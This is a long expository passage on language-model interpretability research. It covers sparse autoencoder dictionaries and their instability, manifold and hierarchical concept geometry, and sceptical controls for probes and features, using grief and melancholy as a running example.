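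In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic moved to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

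Some features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another, in the smallest dictionary, covered sadness, crying, grief and related distress. It was active when the model completed a prompt about how John felt after he asked to be left alone, and removing it made "sad" less likely relative to "happy".

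A dictionary with 34 million entries still did not cover every concept the model could use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. Roughly, a dictionary needs about a billion working entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If people write about grief more often than melancholy, a dictionary would therefore probably need fewer entries to include grief.

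The reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no entry of its own in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Still, the dictionary probably lacks many of the model's features. Olah pointed out that the model could discuss small coffee shops and street corners in San Francisco, while the dictionary had entries only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. He estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had resolved, and compared the unresolved ones to dark matter.

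### How one feature becomes several

In a larger dictionary, several narrower features with similar directions often replace one broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. A "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Anthropic described dictionary size as a "knob" that sets how much detail researchers see in the model.

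On the direction view, fine distinctions can appear as separate features when the dictionary is large enough. A small dictionary has one sorrow feature, like the one that covered both sadness and grief. A larger one might have separate features for bereavement, melancholy, homesickness and regret, with directions close together because the concepts have much in common. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover a set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give blurred summaries of them.

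The researchers' best example involved base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one feature for it, and the next size up had three. One of these fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third made no sense to the researchers until they found that it fired on base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

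The digit feature also had a distinct effect on the model's predictions, giving other digits much less support. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token of digits is rarely followed by another. The SAE had no access to the model's predictions, so the split probably reflected something in the network.

The neurons that Cammarata described split because the network was larger, whereas here the network stays the same and only the dictionary grows. Either the network already contained the finer features, or the larger dictionary has divided something that the network represents as a single feature.

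### Why the dictionary might be responsible

Suppose the network in the toy table has only two features, sadness and death, and represents grief by adding them. The SAE still gets a lower loss with a separate entry for grief, so finding that entry does not show that the network has a single feature for grief.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape using two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", needs only one active entry, so it is sparser even though the objects still vary only in colour and shape.

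To test for this in real models, they asked whether dictionaries find canonical units. A canonical list of units would be complete, unique (no other list would do as well) and atomic (no entry could be broken down further). They first moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, mostly using GPT-2. Some entries, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller dictionary's entries at once, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

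Next they trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest may be noise and some may be specific to Einstein, so the result shows that entries have recognisable parts, but not that they consist only of those parts.

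Feature absorption is another problem, and it affects broad features. In the toy table, the solution with the lowest penalty sets sadness to 0 on a passage whose sadness is 3, because the grief entry already includes that sadness. The sadness entry therefore fires on sad texts except those about grief. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature always implies another, absorbing the broader one into the narrower one can keep the reconstruction perfect and lower the sparsity penalty. A researcher who trusted such an entry might conclude that the model does not represent grief as sad. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their Arabic feature, which did not fire on the prefix "al-" in places where a second Arabic feature did.

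Dictionaries also differ by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with its best match in the other and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%, and across nine such dictionaries, about 35% of entries still appeared in only one.

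Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not appear in another run. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less between runs, which is evidence against the conjecture that dictionaries converge on a set of true features as they grow. The older type of SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the others to zero.

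### Replies, and the work of 2026

An SAE is trained only on a network's activations, not on what the network does with them. Yet when Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Defenders can argue that the feature must therefore correspond to something the network uses. This is a good reply to the charge that dictionaries create features from nothing, but it does not settle where the boundaries between features lie, since removing a feature that combined sadness and death would also have sensible effects.

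Bricken and colleagues offer a better argument for compound features, using the word "the" in physics texts as an example. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, its predictions would have to combine words that follow "the" with words common in physics. A dedicated feature allows sharper predictions, such as nouns that follow "the" specifically in physics. Grief could be tested in the same way. If the effects of sadness and death, measured separately, add up to the model's predictions on texts about bereavement, a grief feature is unnecessary. If the model also raises the probability of words that neither sadness nor death makes more likely, the network has computed something specific to grief. The test would be harder in a deep model, where later layers can combine two separate features.

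Leask and colleagues think SAEs can be useful without being canonical, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size to suit the task. That advice is reasonable for detecting or steering a behaviour, but less helpful for finding out whether the network distinguishes grief from melancholy, because the answer could change with the size chosen.

The disagreement between seeds now looks less damaging than it did in 2025. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, and most recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The smaller model and dictionary probably explain part of the difference from the 30% for Llama, since Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with smaller models and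 dictionaries.

The unstable features mattered less to the network. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and meanings. This is mildly encouraging for emotion features, which also concern meaning. But unstable features also appeared less often in text, so a feature for a rare shade of sadness could still be unstable.

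Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Two dictionaries can cover the same region with different directions. In three dimensions, one might use (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in the first has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so they would share no features at a matching threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2, however, the shared region had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so agreement on the region is much weaker evidence than agreement on a feature.

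Researchers can also make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Other groups have tried ordering the entries from coarse to fine, or training on text that the model itself wrote. These methods improve repeatability, but a repeatable entry may still combine several meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAE features. Arora and colleagues also found circuits of neurons that were as small and faithful as those built from dictionary features, which removes one of the main advantages dictionaries had over neurons.

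Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whom Gerasimov and colleagues cite, argue that dictionaries trained from different seeds should be expected to differ when a concept has several dimensions, because more than one dictionary can describe it properly. One dictionary might divide sadness into grief and melancholy, and another into sadness about people and sadness about the past. Both could reconstruct the activations equally well, and neither would show that the network itself distinguishes grief from melancholy.

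## The view that concepts are places in a continuous space

On this view, melancholy is a location in a space of possible states, defined by its distance from grief, boredom, nostalgia and other states. The network can distinguish melancholy from grief without having a neuron or direction for melancholy. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who similarly argue that a concept consists of stable relations and demonstrated this for number concepts.

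The coordinates below are invented to show how this would work. Valence runs from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), and the other three run from 0 to 1. "Lost object" measures how much the feeling concerns a particular person or thing that is gone.

| State | Valence | Arousal | Lost object | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Melancholy | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
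| Homesickness | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The distance between grief and melancholy is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.8² + 0.2²) = 1, and most of it comes from the lost-object axis. Homesickness is closer to grief (0.42) than to melancholy (0.71). On valence and arousal alone, grief and melancholy would be 0.57 apart, and homesickness would be closer to melancholy (0.22) than to grief (0.36). So which emotions are closest depends on the choice of axes. The best evidence for continuous spaces therefore comes from simpler concepts with a known order, such as dates and lengths.

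### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a feature to need several dimensions. It calls a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

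They searched for such features by grouping the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that had similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored how irreducible the result was. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In all three, the activations lay around a circle in calendar order.

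They tested whether models use these circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day α has the position

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

and adding two days corresponds to a turn of about 103°. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle carried nearly everything about the day that the model needed for the task. However, GPT-2 also has a weekday circle and got only 8 of the 49 questions right. A model can evidently have the geometry without being able to calculate with it.

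### A curve for counting characters

To predict the next line break in a document with a fixed line width, a model must compute how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape with more dimensions.) For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after an early layer. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the position in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of whether the next word would fit. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only on predictions of line breaks.

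If the model represented 150 counts along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the vector for 150 would be enormously longer than the vector for 1. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and the neighbours distinguishable. It also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, which would be impossible in one dimension, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full.

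The researchers first noticed the curve through ten dictionary features that fired over overlapping ranges. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so both were active at 50. Such features "tile" the curve, meaning that each covers one stretch of it. Gurnee and colleagues consider the features and the curve equally valid descriptions of the same thing, but say the features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one quantity into many pieces. Someone reading the dictionary entry by entry could find all ten without realising that they measure a single quantity.

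### What distance means

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. An on/off feature has one value, a hierarchy has distances measured along a tree, and a continuous feature might be an interval or a circle. They propose that the network maps these values continuously onto a manifold, with one point for each value. They prove that if cosine similarity also falls with distance for nearby values, the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the distance between the values.

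Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, dates and years. The years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in GPT-2 in almost perfect order, but with more space between recent years. A scale based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, fitted the spacing with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1990 and 1999 are 0.37 apart, compared with 0.08 for 1900 and 1909. They chose the scale after equal spacing had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

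They also acknowledge that their method needs a plausible distance to start from, and that one could be hard to find for emotions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, define the distance between two emotions as the accuracy with which a probe separates them, which avoids the need to choose axes. They found that the resulting space is modestly curved and that a flat approximation describes it well.

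### Finding curves without labels

Researchers who look for a curve of dates or counts have chosen the concept in advance. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, searched for curves without labels. They first examined how autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B represent known curves. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant entries, although a few could have spanned it. On the curve for years, some entries fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade.

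Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not reliably put the pieces back together, because entries for different parts of a curve can have very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries were active at the same time. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

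Here sᵢ is 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often the entry is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the influence of the other entries. Groups of entries with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. One group was new to the researchers and represented the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

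They warn that the method is unreliable when an entry takes part in several manifolds. Emotions pose a further difficulty, because an entry for grief and one for melancholy would have a strongly negative coupling whether they were opposite ends of a curve or two separate concepts that rarely occur together. To show that they lie on a curve, a researcher would have to find overlapping entries that connect them.

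### Categories and hierarchies

Some concepts have no natural order. Mammals, birds, reptiles and fish are kinds of animal, but none lies between two others the way Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model represents such categories as the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. They also proposed that the direction separating a narrower concept from a broader one is perpendicular to the direction of the broader concept. For example, sadness might be (3, 0), grief (3, 1) and melancholy (3, −1). Moving from melancholy to grief adds (0, 2), which changes the kind of sadness but not the amount. They found this geometry in Google's Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns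 are kinds of which others.

The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reran the original researchers' code on a set of emotions, with melancholy listed under sadness, and on five meaningless categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The meaningless categories also formed simplices and had the same perpendicular relations. Joy and sadness were perpendicular too, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so right angles alone are very weak evidence that a model organizes emotions into a hierarchy.

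Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make a more specific prediction. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and proved that this leads to representations that separate broad categories before narrow ones. A simplified case has four words: grief, melancholy, delight and contentment. Suppose the co-occurrence score is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two words of the same kind (both sad or both happy) and 0.2 for a sad word with a happy one. Apart from a component shared by all four words, the strongest pattern in these scores is the contrast between sad and happy:

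sad versus happy: 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1

grief versus melancholy: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Each number is the variance along that contrast. The broad contrast is stronger whenever words of the same kind co-occur more often than words of different kinds.

Nava and Wyart confirmed the order in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score its output tokens. This is better evidence of a hierarchy than right angles are, since their theory gives no reason to expect the same order from random categories. But it also suggests that a hierarchy can arise from word statistics even if no mechanism in the model uses it. The order also means that a plot of only the two or three strongest components could show sadness far from joy but grief almost on top of melancholy, even if a weaker component separated grief from melancholy well.

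### Concepts as bundles of attributes

If melancholy is only a set of coordinates, the concept is just a bundle of attributes. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, has explored this idea using an elephant. Suppose a network represents 1,000 animals and 50 attributes in a space of 50 dimensions. Each attribute has its own direction, and the direction for elephant is the sum of the directions for its attributes, such as big, grey and mammal.

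A dictionary of the 50 attributes could describe every animal, but it would complicate the description of a circuit that stores the claim that elephants are afraid of mice. That circuit would respond to the elephant direction, which the dictionary would express as a combination of dozens of attributes. A dictionary of animals would make that circuit simple to describe, but describing a circuit that responds to size would then take a combination of hundreds of animals. Bushnaq concludes that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

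Critics replied that such a network has no concept of an elephant, only a list of attributes that many circuits each check. If further training taught it how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble, new circuits might check a longer list while the old ones kept checking the original, and nothing would unite the two lists as one concept. Bushnaq answered that any direction can shift slightly during training, so ordinary features have the same problem. He also thinks the example would work if each animal had a random part in addition to its attributes.

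For melancholy, a researcher could look for an association the network makes with a combination of attributes but not with its parts. Medieval doctors blamed melancholy on black bile. If a model mentions black bile when a prompt describes a patient who is gloomy, listless and has lost nobody, but not when the patient has only one or two of these attributes, some circuit must respond to all three together. The prompt would have to avoid the word "melancholy", which could trigger the association by itself.

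*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that bundles of attributes carry a lot of information. It measures each concept's projections on a set of attribute directions, and infers that one concept is a kind of another if it projects strongly on the other's attributes. These inferences recovered many of the relations in WordNet. The result is compatible with the network also storing something about each concept that its attributes leave out.

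### What the view predicts

The continuous view predicts that points between two concepts are meaningful. In the invented table, the point halfway between grief and melancholy is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7), which might represent the sorrow of someone widowed thirty years ago, whose sadness is now only sometimes about the person who died. A network with separate directions for grief and melancholy could also reach that point by adding some of each. Better evidence for the continuous view would be that, at that point, the network becomes more likely to produce words that neither direction favours alone, such as words about mourning that has become a habit.

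Boundaries between concepts should also be gradual. If a researcher rewrote a passage in small steps, so that it described a death last week, then a death long ago, then no death at all, the activations and the model's choice of words should change a little at each step.

On this view, dictionary entries should cover the path from grief to melancholy in overlapping stretches, as the ten features covered the curve for character counts. One entry might cover recent bereavement, the next old losses and another vague regret, and neighbouring entries would both be active on passages near the boundary between them. A larger dictionary would have more entries, each covering a shorter stretch. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this explains much of the feature splitting researchers have observed.

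### Clusters within a continuum

A space can be continuous even if most texts fall in a few small regions of it. If passages about melancholy formed a dense cluster with few passages around it, the network could treat the cluster as a discrete concept.

Categories and continuous positions can coexist. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books to find a curve representing time in Llama 2 7B. Steering along the curve changed the release years the model gave. Weighted sums of the activations also roughly separated the decades, and they separated many of the states on a similar surface for places in the United States.

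If concepts lie on a true continuum rather than in clusters, activations from real text should occupy the space between them, and the model's output should change steadily as an activation moves across that space. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both predictions for weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They also calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. Earlier research had found that activations from real text tend to lie in such regions. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly, which may be why an earlier study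 by Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found that the circle behaved continuously.

The space between days was also nearly empty. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt left the day uncertain, with a flight "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in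 line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

In ordinary web text, the seven days formed distinct clusters only after the researchers corrected for differences between excerpts. Before the correction, activations for the same day were scattered over a distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Much of this scatter came from the surrounding text, and it fell to 0.23 when the researchers put all seven days in turn into each excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average.

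Weekdays are a favourable case for clusters, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Part of the step-like pattern also came from the output scores of the weekday names, although some of it remained when the researchers removed those scores. The result therefore does not show that emotions form clusters, but it does show that a smooth curve drawn through average activations, including those for grief, melancholy and other emotions, is poor evidence of a continuum.

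To test grief and melancholy in the same way, researchers could write sets of passages that share a setting and differ only in the emotion, moving in steps from recent bereavement to sadness without a cause. They would subtract each set's average activation and check whether the remaining activations spread between the two ends or cluster at them. They would then steer the model from one end to the other in equal steps at an early layer. Activations spread along the whole path and a steady change in output would favour a continuum, while a gap and a sudden change would favour two discrete concepts. Human readers would first have to confirm that the passages change in even steps, because uneven passages could also produce a gap in the activations.

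## The view that the tools create what they find

Sceptics accept that something inside a network must differ when it writes about grief rather than melancholy. They doubt that a researcher who reports a "grief direction" has found that difference, because a flexible enough method will find a concept in almost anything.

Suppose a researcher records activations for eight passages about grief and eight about melancholy, then searches 73,728 directions that have nothing to do with either emotion. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight passages out of sixteen, so each direction has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all the grief passages above all the melancholy ones. About six will therefore do so by luck. A linear probe is even more flexible, because it constructs its own direction. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it can almost always reproduce any set of labels on up to 4,097 passages, even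 random ones.

Testing on new passages would show that both of these findings are flukes. The stronger sceptical results concern findings that hold up on new data but reveal little about what the network has learned.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model. A probe that labels "table" as a noun may have found a representation of nouns, or it may only have recognized the word and memorized its label. Memorization also works on new sentences because the same words keep appearing.

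To measure memorization, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so any success had to come from the probe. They then calculated:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

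| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorized nearly everything, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognize there.

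Other researchers objected to the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorization in a way that language does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity means that researchers cannot tell what the probe has exploited, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, so it doesn't show that a property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations, which penalizes complicated probes.

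Newer controls are designed to test for the specific shortcut a probe could rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

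The same design would suit a probe meant to distinguish grief from melancholy. Suppose 80% of the hospital scenes in a collection are about grief and 80% of the autumn scenes are about melancholy. A probe that detects only the setting will score 80%, and it will still score about 80% if the researcher shuffles the labels within each setting. If the real probe scores 95%, the extra 15 points must come from something other than the setting.

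The comparison also needs enough examples. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, trained linear probes on 36,308 Reddit comments, only 39 of which were labeled "grief". If a researcher held back a fifth of those 39 for testing, one comment would change the measured detection rate by about 12 percentage points.

### Descriptions that change with the texts

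Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for BERT, an early transformer from Google, using four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase.

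Annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in 82% of those that lay furthest along a random direction. They found one in only 14% of sets drawn at random. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Random directions looked meaningful because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. The four collections also occupied separate regions of the space, so each supplied a different group of neighbours.

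Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of BERT's final-layer output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions, so the result does not refute Cammarata's claims about MLP neurons. The advice from Bolukbasi and colleagues to test every description on several collections of text still applies to MLP neurons, as does the comparison with random directions. Some patterns did hold across collections. For 5.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more common as the neuron's value increased in both novels and Wikipedia passages, or steadily less common in both, which is about twice the rate expected by chance.

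Emotion vectors raise the same doubt, because researchers build them from stories that a model wrote on request. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the vectors for Google's Gemma 2 27B and applied them to documents from public collections. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907. This high correlation is partly to be expected, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar readings on almost any activation.

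Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. In selected examples, the vectors were active across whole stretches of emotional text. A researcher who looked only at the top token could therefore misread a vector that responds to the right passages.

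### Explainable features from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a tool finds a concept in one, the concept must come from the text, the network's architecture or the tool itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this as a check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

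For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 dictionary entries. It then used each description to judge whether the entry had fired on the marked tokens in a passage. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

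In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the entries in random networks depend on each word having a consistent embedding. One of their hypotheses is that embeddings are already sums of a few directions and that random layers largely preserve this structure. If an embedding is D·z, where z lists the strengths of a few features and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (W·D)·z, which has new directions but the same features at the same strengths. An SAE could then find an entry that fires on "funeral", and the description "the word 'funeral'" would get an excellent score.

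The researchers therefore measured how widely each entry's activation was spread across different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ·log₂(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on token t. Entropy is 0 for an entry that fires only on "funeral" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight words, such as "funeral", "widow" and "condolences". Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, while entries in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that an entry is abstract. The entry must also have a description that predicts when it fires.

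Heap and colleagues' result means that a good description of an SAE feature is not enough evidence that training produced it, though they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A researcher who thinks they have found a grief direction should repeat the whole procedure, using the same passages, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the grief passages mention funerals more often than the others, the random copy will separate them too, so only the trained network's advantage over it is evidence of learning. The researcher should also compare the result with word embeddings, where Hollowell found much of the arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors.

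### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers and built from a set of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so an SAE could reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss the rarer features.

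Korznikov and colleagues next used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which determine the texts that each entry responds to. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single entries (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

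The third baseline is less random than it sounds. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to the starting point, then

new direction = 0.8·(starting point) + 0.6·(feature)

satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Training can therefore move every entry a long way towards something real. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some tests. With completely fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. Scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of entries had interpretability scores above 0.7.

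However, single entries detected concepts almost as well when the directions were completely random, and at one setting both versions scored 0.70. The researchers attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance. Finding an entry that matches grief is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned a grief feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that new SAEs should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

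### Mappings that fit any network

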